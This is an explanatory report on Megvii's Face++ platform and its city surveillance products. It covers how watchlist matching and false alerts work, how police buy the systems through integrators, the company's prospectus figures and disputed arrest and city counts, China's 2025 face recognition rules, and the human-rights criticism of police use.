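# Megvii's Face++ platform and its use in Chinese public security systems

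## What Face++ is and what Megvii sells to cities

Megvii Technology is a Beijing company that develops face recognition and other computer vision software, and sells cameras and servers that run it. Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu founded it in October 2011. A year later it launched Face++, an online platform to which programmers can send photographs for analysis. In May 2015 it added FaceID, an online identity check, and that autumn it released its first intelligent camera and opened its City IoT ("internet of things", meaning networked devices) business, according to the chronology in Megvii's *Leader and Practitioner in AI*. AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported in August 2019 that Megvii launched its first smart camera for security applications, including police use. City IoT brought in 73% of Megvii's revenue in the first half of 2019, according to The Star's *Alibaba-backed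 startup tests investors' appetite for AI security in Hong Kong* (2019).

The Face++ platform and the products Megvii sells to cities differ in how customers get them and what customers pay for, so a claim about one may be false of the other. Journalists often use "Face++" to mean Megvii itself or any face recognition it makes.

### The platform and the city products

Face++ is a service that lets software developers add face recognition to their own apps. A firm signs up, obtains a digital key and has its program send images over the internet to Megvii's servers, which return a result. This connection is called an application programming interface (API). Megvii's *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), the draft prospectus for a planned listing in Shanghai, sets out the terms. Anyone may try the basic functions for free, up to a speed limit, and commercial users generally pay per call. The customers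 mentioned in the prospectus are online finance, ride-hailing and rental platforms that need to check identities, and cosmetics sellers whose shoppers try on make-up on a screen. With Megvii's permission, a customer can also install a software development kit (SDK) and run the recognition without the cloud.

City IoT consists of equipment that must be installed and connected. City governments use it for public safety, traffic and street management, while housing compounds, business parks and shops use it for entrances, car parks and security. Megvii writes the algorithms and the operating software, and either buys the cameras and servers or has contract manufacturers build them. The analysis is split among the cameras, boxes that each handle 4, 8 or 16 video feeds, and central servers. Megvii sells these systems project by project, typically bidding alongside a system integrator, a contractor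 that combines several suppliers' products into one system.

Megvii's English home page also separates the two, listing Face++ under "Developer" and the city products under "Solutions". But they share core technology. According to the prospectus, both Face++ and Kunlun, the software platform Megvii then offered to cities, use variants of ResNet, a neural network design from 2015. Face++ also has the functions that a surveillance system needs. In Face++'s *Face Search (1:N)*, as of September 2026, Megvii lists security surveillance, "blacklist alerting" and "public area search" among the common uses, and offers to install the search on a customer's own premises. The products therefore differ more in packaging and contract than in what their algorithms can do. The distinction still matters for evidence, because a trace of Face++ in a program shows that a developer used the platform, not that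 Megvii built the system around it.

### From a face in the street to an alert

A police watchlist system performs identification, comparing one face with every face in a stored list to find out who the person is. First, software at the camera finds the faces in the picture, takes several shots of each and keeps the best.

A neural network then converts that shot into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. The numbers do not correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose. Engineers train the network on many photographs until two pictures of the same person yield similar lists and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. The operator has already put the watchlist photographs through the same network, so the computer searches a collection of these lists. Face++ also works this way. Its storage service holds facial data, and a user cannot download or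 display the original pictures from it.

The software then compares the new list with each stored one and gives each pair a similarity score. A watchlist of N faces produces N scores, and the system raises an alert when the highest reaches a threshold T the operator has chosen. For Face++ searches, where scores run from 0 to 1, Megvii recommends a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, and at least 0.85 where security is important.

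Police searches also differ in whether they use a threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a search with T = 0 "investigation" and a search with T above 0 "identification". A detective with a still from a robbery can search without a threshold and look through the closest candidates the software returns. A camera at a station entrance needs a threshold because otherwise every passenger would produce a result.

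Last, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to act. This step is hard to skip when images are poor. NIST (2018) found that for at least 10% of images, those with marked ageing or substandard quality, the search often succeeded but with scores so low that human judgement was needed to tell correct matches from false positives. Algorithms have improved since, but the angle and lighting of faces filmed from above a crowd are still uncontrolled.

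### Checking a claimed identity

Banks and phones use a simpler process called verification, in which a person claims an identity and the software compares their face with the one stored for that identity. Face++'s *Face Comparing (1:1)* lists account login, payment and document checks as typical uses. The software again produces a score, this time from 0 to 100. Megvii suggests a threshold of 80 or more for financial transactions and border control, 70 to 80 for ordinary logins, and 60 to 70 for low-stakes uses.

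Megvii explains in its guide to face verification on Face++ that a lower threshold lets more genuine users through but may also produce more false matches. A higher threshold turns more genuine users away. Megvii suggests asking for another picture when a score is close to the threshold. That suits a customer trying to verify their identity on a phone, but a passer-by on a watchlist camera is not trying to match anybody and may not know the camera is there.

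City IoT also includes verification. The prospectus describes a commercial bank whose branches used Megvii's building products to check customers' identities before transfers, so a City IoT contract alone is not evidence of a police watchlist.

### Why a long watchlist produces false alerts

An illustrative calculation shows how much the two tasks differ. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in ten million comparisons, an assumed rate that describes no real Megvii system. Suppose also that the comparisons are independent and that the watchlist holds 100,000 faces, the size Megvii gives for some of its cameras.

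Each passer-by who is not on the list undergoes 100,000 comparisons. The chance that at least one of them produces a false match is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. If 100,000 such people walk past, about 1,000 of them trigger a false alert. Now let 10 people who are on the list walk past as well, and let the system catch 9. The police receive roughly 1,004 alerts, and 9 of these are right. That is one in 112, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 points to the right person.

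If a bank used the same software and 100,000 impostors each tried to get into one account, the expected number of false matches would be 100,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 0.01. The software is equally accurate at the bank and in the street, but the street system makes ten billion comparisons instead of 100,000, and it looks for ten people in a crowd made up almost entirely of others.

If the list were cut to 1,000 faces but still included the same ten wanted people, false alerts would fall to about 10, and 9 alerts in 19 would be right. Lower accuracy would soon make the number of false alerts unmanageable. For unlocking phones, Megvii claims a false match rate below one in a million, which is ample for a device that compares each face only with its owner's. A rate of exactly one in a million, applied to the list of 100,000, would produce about 9,500 false alerts from the same crowd.

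Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. People who closely resemble someone on the list will tend to set off the system every time they pass, while most people never will. If the average error rate stays the same, the expected number of false matches is still 1,000, but they fall repeatedly on fewer people. A commuter who resembles someone on the list is therefore worse off than the independence assumption implies.

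Such a system can still be useful to the police. Before any alert, the chance that a given passer-by in the example is on the list is about one in 10,000. After an alert it is one in 112, about ninety times higher. An officer who spends half a minute on each pair of pictures could check the whole batch in a little over eight hours. The harm depends largely on whether anyone checks the pictures before stopping people, and also on whether the officer understands the score. On the Face++ comparison page, Megvii describes the score as indicating the probability that two faces belong to the same person. An officer who read a watchlist score of 85 that way would be badly wrong in this example, because almost every alert is false however high the threshold.

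### The cameras and the city platform

Megvii sells its network cameras under the name Minguan. In July 2026 Megvii's *智能网络摄像机* ("Intelligent network cameras") listed two- to eight-megapixel models that can capture up to 30 people in one frame. Some models can also recognise people on the spot, around the clock, from a stored list of up to 100,000. Megvii promises steady performance at night and in dense crowds, but the same source gives no false match rate, which a buyer would need to repeat the calculation above with real numbers. The headline claim for Face++ search is "up to 99% Top-10 accuracy" on more than a million faces. This measures how often the right person appears among the first ten candidates, not how often someone who is not on the list sets off an alert.

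The cameras can send pictures and data to other platforms through an SDK or through two technical standards, which Megvii lists as GB/T 1400 and GB/T 28181. GB/T 28181 is China's national standard for linking public-safety video systems. A camera that follows it can feed a police network, but so can many other cameras on the Chinese market, and compatibility doesn't show who bought the device. Megvii describes using the cameras to let people through a gate, record attendance, open doors and greet visitors. It doesn't mention police watchlists, arrests or recognition of ethnicity.

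The software for a whole city is called Tianshu. In April 2025, Megvii's *旷视天枢* described it as a layer between a city's cameras and the departments that use them. Tianshu takes in the video, assigns algorithms to machines, and spreads the work over central servers and smaller machines at the district, town or street level. The algorithms may come from several companies, so a face match in a city that runs Tianshu may not have come from Megvii's algorithm.

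Tianshu also includes Taiyi, a large multimodal model (one that handles more than one kind of data, such as images and text), and more than a hundred small models that each do one job. Megvii's stated reason is that cities want to detect many uncommon things for which few example pictures exist. Building a conventional detector for each would require collecting and labelling photographs first. Megvii claims that the large model lets a city create new detectors without any examples, then improve them with tools for further training on data from its own cameras. The page lists street maintenance, emergencies, construction sites and street order as applications. It doesn't mention face recognition or the police, although Megvii offers the platform to "all departments" of a city.

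The English-language pages are vaguer still. In *Smart City*, Megvii commits itself to "social stability" and to tackling "security hazards" but does not name an agency that would do either. On its home page, it recommends the cameras for detecting people and vehicles and for "city control". It also advertises a "Rapid Deployment Kit" for image searches, real-time analysis and "multiple occurrence analysis", which it does not explain.

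Megvii was far more direct with investors. In its 2021 prospectus, it lists the target customers for its "smart public safety" product as the technology and law enforcement departments of public security organs (the police) at every level. The product searches video for people and vehicles together and traces their movements. It also combines data from several sources into files and automatically flags what Megvii calls hidden high-value information. Kunlun, the platform at the time, could group records that appeared to show the same subject and cross-match data sets. Megvii's example is an unnamed, densely populated city in eastern China whose public security bureau was short of staff to monitor public safety and track suspects. Megvii's system analysed the bureau's camera footage in real time.

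The prospectus shows that Megvii built and sold products for police use. The later product pages do not prove that it stopped, because a company under scrutiny has reasons to leave police customers out of its advertising, and Tianshu may be a different product for different departments. In the eastern Chinese case, Megvii does not say whether the bureau ran a face watchlist, how many people were on it, or how often the alerts were wrong.

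## How the products reach police and local governments

Police forces that use Megvii's products usually buy them from another company, which signs the contract with the police, orders equipment or software from Megvii and delivers a working system. This makes Megvii's police sales hard to trace and leaves it unclear whom Megvii's promises against misuse cover.

### From tender to installation

Megvii's customers in its City IoT business are mostly system integrators, which assemble systems for the agencies that will operate them, such as public security bureaus (local police authorities). When Megvii signs a contract with an integrator, it counts only the integrator as its customer, even though another organisation will use the system. AVCJ quoted this rule from the draft prospectus that Megvii filed in August 2019 for a planned listing in Hong Kong.

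A sale typically starts when a city or its police publish a tender, which sets out what they want and invites companies to bid. An integrator prepares a bid, often writing the proposal with Megvii. If the integrator wins, it signs a contract with the agency and buys the cameras, servers or software from Megvii under a second contract. Chinese authorities publish many of their contracts with integrators, but the integrators' contracts with Megvii are private.

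Two searches found no tender or award notice naming Megvii. A contract for another manufacturer's cameras shows how such a sale works. In 常州市公安局's *2022 年常州市主城区（天宁区）视频监控智能化建设工程项目合同* (2023), the buyers are the public security bureau of Changzhou, a city in eastern China, and the government of Tianning, one of its districts. The seller is Jiangsu Mobile Information System Integration, which won a tender that the city's procurement centre held on 23 December 2022. The price is 30,688,710 yuan, of which 27.1 million is for "front-end" equipment, mainly the cameras, 2.8 million for renting fibre-optic lines and 0.8 million for network equipment. The first item on the equipment list is a four-megapixel camera from Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker. It has its own processor and is of a type that turns video into searchable records of people and vehicles.

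Hikvision is not a party to this contract. If it sold the cameras directly to the integrator and counted customers as Megvii does, its records would list Jiangsu Mobile's company as the customer and would not include the Changzhou police. The police and the district government both signed the contract, and a joint purchase does not establish which of them watches the video.

The manufacturer of police equipment is sometimes hard to identify. In August 2023 the police in Luoyang, a city in central China, bought face recognition equipment for 730,000 yuan from a local firm, Luoyang Pengxin Electronic Technology. The price in the contract, 洛阳市公安局's *洛阳市公安局人像识别前端设备采购项目* (2023), covers software, installation, training and warranty repairs. The manufacturer is not among the signatories, and the main terms leave product names and specifications to a separate supply list. A failed search for Megvii's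 name is therefore weak evidence that the police do not use its products.

### The money in the 2019 prospectus

Outsiders got their first detailed view of Megvii's sales from its Hong Kong filing, mostly through press reports. *MEGVII Files Prospectus at Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (Zhou, 2019) lists total revenue of 67.8 million yuan in 2016, 313.2 million in 2017 and 1,426.9 million in 2018. AVCJ reported that City IoT's share of revenue rose from about 27% in 2016 to about three quarters in 2018. Multiplying these shares by total revenue gives City IoT's approximate revenue for those two years. Taipei Times reported the amounts for the first half of 2019.

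| Period | Total revenue (million yuan) | City IoT share | City IoT revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67.8 | about 27% | about 18 |
| 2018 | 1,426.9 | about 75% | about 1,070 |
| First half of 2019 | 949 | 73% | 694.8 |

City IoT sales grew nearly sixtyfold in two years, from a very small base. Taipei Times reported that they rose 270% in the first half of 2019 from a year earlier. That implies sales of about 188 million yuan in the first half of 2018 and roughly 880 million in the second half, so City IoT earned less in the first half of 2019 than in the six months before. A likely reason is that Megvii sells these systems project by project and completes more of them late in the year. Comparing one half-year with another can therefore suggest a boom or a decline that isn't real.

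The rest of the revenue in early 2019 came from two smaller businesses. "Personal IoT" brought in 207.2 million yuan, or 21.8%, and products for warehouses and logistics about 5%. Feng (2020), in *There Is No Unbreachable Moat around Megvii*, put the part of this from personal devices such as phones at 9% of total revenue. That leaves about 13% for the online services, which are the FaceID identity check and Face++, the platform that made Megvii famous.

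Feng also gives City IoT's share of revenue in the same half-year as 93%, which seems to contradict the 73% in the filing. The higher figure appears to be a share of project sales only. City IoT's 694.8 million yuan is about 94% of the roughly 742 million that City IoT and logistics earned together.

These percentages cover all City IoT customers, not only the police. Taipei Times listed government agencies, hospitals and real-estate developers among the major clients, and even a hospital's entrance cameras count towards City IoT. Megvii had 339 corporate clients for this business in mid-2019, an average of about two million yuan each for the half-year if all of them bought something in that period. The number of agencies using the products could be higher or lower than 339, because an integrator can supply several police forces and a force can buy through several integrators.

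Only 4.9% of Megvii's revenue in the first half of 2019 came from outside mainland China, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*. The company also acknowledged receiving more than 200 million yuan in Chinese government grants since 2016, Zhao (2019) reported in *Smart Surveillance Startup Applies for Hong Kong IPO*.

### Whether Megvii deals with the police directly

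An unnamed industry expert quoted in Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) said that nobody had found that Megvii had worked directly with public security bodies. The expert described integrators, Megvii's usual clients, as "agents" between technology companies and buyers that can include government agencies. Three days earlier, Zhao had written on Caixin's technology portal that Megvii and its rivals had "armed police departments in China with their technology".

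Both statements can be true, because the expert was talking about who works with whom and Zhao was talking about whose technology the police have. Detectives can search faces with Megvii's algorithm every day even if their bureau has never signed an agreement with Megvii.

Megvii's marketing to the police is also compatible with the expert's claim, because "customer" has different meanings in Megvii's Shanghai prospectus and its Hong Kong accounts. The 2021 prospectus lists police departments among the target customers, meaning the organisations Megvii designed the product for, whereas a customer in the accounts is the company that signed the contract.

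The expert's claim is poor evidence that Megvii did not work directly with the police. The expert is anonymous, and Caixin does not report that this person had seen Megvii's contracts. The expert also said only that nobody had found direct work, not that there was none. AVCJ wrote that "most" City IoT customers were integrators, and Feng wrote that integrators were "a significant portion" of Megvii's direct customers for project work. Neither identified the remaining customers, so some may have been public agencies.

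The word "directly" is also important here. Megvii typically helps integrators develop their proposals before any contract is signed, and a proposal for a police system has to meet the specification that the police have written. Megvii would therefore ordinarily know who was going to use its software. It may be involved in a police project even when its accounts list the integrator as the customer.

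### The promise to refuse abusive customers

Megvii's Hong Kong prospectus had a section on ethics. According to Dai's *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*, the company set out eight core principles, including human oversight, accountability and privacy protection. It also announced a confidential procedure for employees to raise concerns and an AI ethics committee that would report to the board. Yin Qi, then the chief executive, told investors in a letter that "these are real policies, not mere words", and added that challenges remained.

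Megvii also claimed to check its supply chain thoroughly and promised not to do business with customers who use its technology to abuse civil or human rights. AVCJ objected that many of these customers are not the end users. An integrator that installs a camera network and hands it over to the police has not itself abused anyone's rights, even if the police later do. Read literally, the promise would give Megvii no reason to refuse that integrator. AVCJ called this a potential transparency problem and did not report a case in which Megvii had exploited the gap.

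Megvii could close the gap by requiring every integrator to name the end user and include the same conditions in its contract with that user. Press accounts of the prospectus do not mention such a requirement. Even with one, the conditions would be harder to enforce than those on Face++. Megvii can stop processing the pictures that a developer sends to its servers, but a city system runs largely on cameras and servers that the end user controls. Megvii could withhold updates or repairs, but the installed equipment might keep working without them.

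Megvii warned in its prospectus that it could not assure investors that its measures against misuse would always be effective, or that nobody would use its technology in ways it had not intended, according to Caixin Global. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not an admission that misuse had taken place.

Megvii's prospectus named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of the committee, but he denied ever joining. He told IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, that Megvii had approached him in mid-2019 and that he had declined later that year, before the committee was "ever assembled" (*Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, 2020).

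When Megvii listed Lagarrigue as a committee member in its filing at the end of August, he had either already declined or not yet accepted. In the second case, the committee that Megvii had described as set up had not yet come together. This rests on Lagarrigue's word, and overeager drafting may explain the listing. Megvii's reply, published by IPVM, concerns a different matter and does not address his account.

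### The Shanghai application

Megvii never sold shares under the 2019 prospectus. According to The Standard's *Megvii denies giving up on HK but eyeing Star*, the company's Hong Kong application lapsed in February 2020, and Megvii, by then on a US trade blacklist, discussed listing instead on the Star Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

In March 2021 the Shanghai Star exchange accepted Megvii's application to raise about 6 billion yuan for review. It had not yet approved the listing, despite the Biometric Update headline *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai Star exchange*. Megvii planned to sell 253.4 million Chinese depositary receipts, which trade in China and represent shares in a company registered abroad. In *Nod for VIE-structured Chinese AI developer Megvii to list*, Zhang took the later approval as a sign that more companies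 with a similar offshore structure could list at home.

Megvii passed the Shanghai exchange's review in September 2021 but still had to register the offering with China's securities regulator. It was waiting for that registration when the process stopped in March 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Backed AI Startup Megvii Revives Shanghai IPO Dreams*. *Megvii Tech Resumes Shanghai Listing Application Procedures* (Wong, 2023) reports that the process stopped because Megvii's financial information had gone out of date, and resumed on 15 July after an update.

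Megvii never received registration for its STAR Market IPO and withdrew its application in November 2024, 38 months after passing the review, according to 竞合人工智能's *旷视科技就这么没了* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese business site TMTPost. Strom's *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market* also reported the cancellation. As a private company, Megvii does not have to publish the regular accounts required of a listed one. It can therefore withhold its City IoT revenue, and no figures comparable to those for 2019 have been published for 2025 or 2026.

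### The city business in 2025 and 2026

The title of the TMTPost article means roughly "Megvii is gone, just like that", and much of the old company has left. Yin now chairs Qianli Technology, a car company, and StepFun, which develops large AI models. Tang Wenbin, another founder, started the robotics company Dexmal in March 2025. Megvii's warehouse robots became a separate business in July 2024, and Dexmal bought it in June 2026. Some of the older face recognition income had disappeared years before these changes. Sales to companies linked to Ant, the payments group that used Megvii's technology for face scans, fell from 25.66 million yuan in 2018 to 22,200 yuan in 2020.

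Megvii is still operating. *旷视科技董事长兼CEO赵康：TMF决定物理世界AI场景的纵深* (环球网, 2026) reports that its chairman and chief executive, Zhao Kang, spoke about AI agents for the physical world at a computing conference in Zhengzhou in July 2026. That month Megvii also shared a second-class national prize for scientific and technological progress. A notice on the finance site CNFOL describes the winning project as computing and communications technology for wide-area video networks. Tsinghua University led the project, and China Tower, which runs the country's mobile phone masts, took part. The prize shows that Megvii has worked on large camera networks, but not who uses them.

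Megvii now calls its main business "physical space operations". According to 新浪财经's *旷视聚焦“物理空间运营”，智能体成为AI应用落地新引擎* (2026), its driving, robotics and consumer electronics units have become independent, and insiders expect 2026 to be Megvii's first profitable year. The article reads like an advertisement and does not name the insiders. A profit would be a large change from 2018 to mid-2021, when Megvii lost 14.6 billion yuan, according to the TMTPost article. Much of that loss may have been an accounting effect. In the first half of 2019, Megvii reported a loss of 5.2 billion yuan, partly because the value of its preferred shares had changed, but an adjusted profit of 32.7 million yuan.

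With those units gone, cameras and software for cities and buildings probably make up a larger part of what remains. Megvii was advertising its Tianshu city platform in April 2025 and its recognition cameras in July 2026. One use it lists for Tianshu is 一网统管, "unified management through one network", a Chinese policy term for running a city's services from a shared platform. A city management office may buy such a platform, with the police as one user among several, so the tender's title might not include the word "police".

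### What the 2025 rules ask of police

Megvii's promise about customers may not cover the organisation that uses face recognition, but Chinese law now places duties on that organisation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology in March 2025, and the measures took effect on 1 June. The duties fall on the "personal information handler", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. For a police watchlist, that is normally the police rather than the integrator or Megvii. The measures do not apply to developing the technology or training its algorithms.

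Anyone who installs face recognition in a public place may do so only if it is needed for public security, and must keep the area of collection reasonable and put up prominent signs. The organization or person handling the data must assess the effects on personal information beforehand. Once they store the faces of 100,000 people, they have 30 working days to file with the internet regulator at provincial level or above. A single Megvii camera of the largest type would hold that many faces if its list were full.

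Police can easily meet the public security condition, since public security is their job. They often do not need consent either. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, state bodies may process personal data without consent where their legal duties require it, and they need not notify people when doing so would obstruct those duties. Police can therefore post a sign saying that a camera recognises faces without ever telling the people on its watchlist that they are on it. Neither law requires police to tell the public which company made the algorithm.

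## How many cities and arrests: the company's figures and the press's

In press reports from 2018 and 2019, the number of arrests made with Megvii's technology ranges from 2,000 to 10,000, and the number of cities using it ranges from 32 to more than 260. Megvii supplied some of these figures. Others have no stated source, and the figure of 2,000 probably does not refer to arrests made with Megvii's technology.

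### The published figures

The earliest total came from Zhang Xin, Megvii's marketing manager, in the Washington Post's *In China, facial recognition is sharp end of a drive for total surveillance* (2018). Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (Barrett, 2018) credited the next one to Workers' Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. *Megvii's Computer Vision AI Technology in 2G, 2B and 2C Segments* (Liang, 2019) attributed an arrest total and a count of police contracts to the company. The same arrest total appears without a source in Biometric Update's *Chinese facial recognition unicorn Megvii reportedly considering IPO* and the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. Bloomberg published the highest figures, which AVCJ repeated without explaining where Bloomberg got them. The last row of the table comes from Megvii's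 Hong Kong prospectus.

| Date | Published by | Arrests | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Washington Post | 4,000 since the start of 2016, about 1,000 of them in Hangzhou | – |
| October 2018 | Barrett | some 2,000 suspects since 2016 | – |
| March 2019 | Biometric Update | more than 5,000 since 2016 | – |
| May 2019 | Liang | over 5,000 wanted suspects in two years | police contracts in 32 |
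| May 2019 | Bloomberg, relayed by AVCJ | about 10,000 | more than 260 |
| June 2019 | South China Morning Post | more than 5,000 fugitives since 2016 | – |
| August 2019 | Megvii's prospectus | – | 112, up from 30 in 2016 |

The three appearances of "5,000" are probably repeats of one company figure. If Liang's two years began in 2016, as the other counts do, the figure dates from early 2018, soon after Zhang's 4,000. It doesn't contradict Bloomberg's 10,000, which may be more recent. Going from 4,000 in January 2018 to 10,000 in May 2019 would have required about 375 such arrests a month, a little over twice the earlier rate. Megvii's sales to cities were growing faster than that, so 10,000 is plausible, but no published evidence confirms it.

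Barrett wrote that Skynet, the English name for a national video surveillance programme that China launched in 2005, now included millions of AI-enhanced cameras thanks to Face++, and that these had helped police catch the 2,000 suspects. *China Deploys "SkyNet" Facial Recognition, Can Compare 3 Billion Faces Per Second* (2018), a blog's account of the Workers' Daily story, attributes the arrests to a system running in 16 provinces, cities and regions. Asia Times, citing the state news agency Xinhua, gives a similar number for a single unnamed province in one year. It mentions Hikvision as the company believed to have worked on the system, and doesn't mention Megvii. The two accounts are also hard to reconcile, because if one province caught about 2,000 fugitives in a year, 16 regions should have caught many more in two years.

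Megvii did have some part in Skynet. Business Insider's *Inside the creepy and impressive startup funded by the Chinese government*, based on a visit to Megvii in 2018, reported that police were already using Face++ in the programme. Xie Yinan, a Megvii vice president, described the product as a server that Megvii sells to the police, so "Face++" here means its recognition software in general and not the online platform. (The wall of screens at Megvii's headquarters was also called "Skynet", after the computer system in the *Terminator* films, which has not helped to keep the two apart.)

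Xie also told Business Insider that Megvii had no access to the police's data. If so, Megvii had to rely on police forces for its arrest counts. Slashdot's *Facial Recognition Algorithms -- Plus 1.8 Billion Photos -- Leads to 567 Arrests* reports that its rival Yitu openly attributes its figures to local authorities. Yitu counts nine suspects in Hangzhou during the G20 summit of September 2016. Megvii's figure of 1,000 for the same city covers about two years, so the two do not conflict, but they show how much a total depends on the period and on what police count as help from an algorithm. Where a city uses several suppliers, more than one of them could claim the same arrest.

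### The gap between 112 and 260 cities

AVCJ pointed out in September 2019 that Bloomberg's city count did not fit Megvii's own. According to Taipei Times, Megvii described its 112 cities as 38% of the national total. This implies a total of about 295, roughly the number of Chinese cities at prefecture level or above, which are large administrative areas that include countryside and smaller towns. If Bloomberg had used the same definition, Megvii would have been in nearly 90% of them. Bloomberg must have counted something else or got the number wrong.

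Counting county-level cities could explain much of the gap. China had about 375 of them at the time, most of them inside a larger city. If Megvii's 112 cities contained the average number, including them would add about 140 and bring the total to just over 250. But Megvii would have needed a presence in practically all of those 140, and there is no evidence that Bloomberg counted this way. Foreign cities might add a few more. Liang reports that Megvii sold its city products to over 20 countries in 2018, though sales abroad were a very small part of its revenue.

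There is better evidence for sales through partners. Megvii has a documented rule of treating the system integrator as its customer, and it may count cities the same way. Press accounts of the prospectus differ on this point. Caixin Global wrote of 339 corporate clients "from 112 cities", which suggests the clients are based in those cities, while AVCJ wrote that cities "used" the systems. If Caixin Global's wording is accurate, an integrator based in Hangzhou that installs cameras in five other cities adds only Hangzhou to the total. Partners can also put Megvii's software inside their own products. Business Insider reported that Alibaba had integrated Face++ into City Brain, a platform for managing traffic and emergencies that six local governments were using.

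The figure of 260 may also have been a marketing total that included trials or single sales. Companies in this business attract publicity with such numbers. The South China Morning Post's *This state-backed AI unicorn has helped Chinese police arrest 10,000 criminals* is about CloudWalk, another of Megvii's rivals, and gives the same round number as Bloomberg's report on Megvii. This is evidence of a habit in the industry, but not that anyone inflated the figure of 260. Still, 112 deserves more trust than 260, because a company can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus.

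Neither number is a count of police forces, since the prospectus figure covers all City IoT customers. Liang's 32 cities is the closest figure to a police count, but it is hard to reconcile with the anonymous expert's statement in Caixin Global that nobody had found Megvii working directly with public security bodies. One of the two claims may be wrong, or Megvii may have counted contracts that integrators signed with the police. Liang's figure may also have been out of date when it was published, since it is close to the 30 cities that Megvii served in 2016 and appears beside an arrest total that probably dates from early 2018.

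Even a full list of contracts would not show how many police forces use the technology. In a study of Chinese government purchases of surveillance equipment, ChinaFile warns that what officials buy is "far from an infallible predictor of what they install".

Megvii does not appear to have published a new total for arrests or police customers since 2021. Its description of the Tianshu city platform covers what the software can do but gives no number of cities, and its English page on smart cities gives none either. Yin Qi, who used to defend the police work in public, stepped down in November 2024, according to an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). The June 2019 figure of 112 cities is therefore the best available, but it is more than seven years old, and the present number could be much higher or lower.

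### What an arrest count leaves out

Even an accurate arrest total would show little about how well a system works, because it leaves out false alerts and everyone else whose face was scanned. In the earlier example of a watchlist camera, police caught the same nine people whether the system raised about 1,000 false alerts or about 10, so a company that published only arrests would report the same figure in both cases.

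Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of Megvii's system in a Chinese police force, or an error rate from such an audit. Yuan Peijiang, whom Asia Times describes as the lead developer of the Skynet face recognition system, claimed an accuracy of up to 99.8%, but Asia Times does not explain what the percentage measures. If it meant that the software wrongly flagged 0.2% of passers-by, a station with 100,000 daily passengers would get 200 false alerts a day.

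Business Insider mentions a 35% error rate for Face++ on the faces of darker-skinned women. This matches a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested whether commercial software could tell women from men in photographs. That is a serious fault, but the figure measures errors in classifying gender, not how often the software matches a face to the wrong person.

It is also hard to know which arrests would have happened anyway. Shine's *Chinese police nab murder suspect with facial recognition* describes a case in Chongqing in which a camera in a square, from a supplier it doesn't name, flagged a man as the suspect in a 2002 robbery and murder. Qiu Rui, the officer who received the alert, found it hard to tell whether this was the same person after 17 years. Qiu trusted the system as "usually more reliable than human eyes", and police then looked into the man's phone calls. The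 arrest probably depended largely on the camera, since police had failed to find the suspect for so long. But the case would have added one arrest to the total even if detectives had already been about to arrest him. Qiu's reasoning is also worrying, because an officer who defers to the software when unsure will miss some of its mistakes.

The word "fugitive" also doesn't specify what a person has done. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese fugitive's face lets him down after 10 years on the run* reports that police using face recognition at a gems expo in Hunan province caught 65 fugitives, including a man who had lost a court case and disappeared without paying his debts. The article does not identify the supplier of the system.

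The Washington Post thought it "very likely" that Megvii's arrest total included some of the dozens of dissidents, citizen journalists and petitioners (people who bring complaints to the government) police detained in and around Hangzhou at the time of the G20 summit. The newspaper did not identify anyone Megvii's software had picked out, so this is an inference from time and place. The inference is reasonable because Human Rights Watch had found that documents for a police data project, the "Police Cloud", listed petitioners as potential targets of surveillance.

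### The argument over police use

When a reporter touring Megvii's headquarters in 2017 asked Yin about the Orwellian look of the cameras there, Yin replied that "this helps catch bad guys", according to the Star Tribune's *The first billion-dollar startup in facial recognition has emerged* (2017), a reprint from The Economist. In the 2019 interview with the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Megvii investor Alibaba, Yin said that Megvii wanted AI to "change lives for the better" and that technology was "99 per cent good". The company added that it required clients not to use its products to infringe human rights, and that its aims were "commercial, not political".

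Yin also called face recognition "a very small use of our recognition engine" and pointed to warehouses and factories in Japan and South Korea. Those examples were selective, since Megvii's main business was City IoT in mainland China, though City IoT covers more than face recognition.

Megvii also argues that its products make cities run better. On its smart city page, the company promises smoother traffic, a better living environment and data that departments can share. Liang gives the example of Shenzhen's Luohu district, where Megvii was working on the problem of bicycles left all over the pavements. Finding a badly parked bicycle does not require identifying anyone, however, so the benefits of such work do not justify a face watchlist. Megvii presents data sharing between departments as an advantage, but it is close to what alarms the company's critics. The Washington Post described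 the Police Cloud as an attempt to link medical records, travel bookings and online purchases to each person's identity card and face.

Xie told Business Insider in 2018 that police systems running Face++ could not operate around the clock and that a server could look for only about 1,000 faces at a time, so any attempt to use the software indiscriminately would fail. He also said the government should write the rules for how police use the system. However, Megvii now advertises single cameras that work day and night with a list of 100,000 faces.

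Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch argued in Fortune that the purpose of these systems was "to weave a tighter net of social control", which would make it harder for people to plan action or push the government to reform. Luciano Floridi, then director of Oxford University's Digital Ethics Lab, rejected the defence that a supplier merely makes a tool. Megvii declined to comment to Fortune. Frances Eve of Chinese Human Rights Defenders told the Washington Post that China treats human rights activists, lawyers, Uighurs and Tibetans as criminals, which implies that "catching bad guys" can include catching them.

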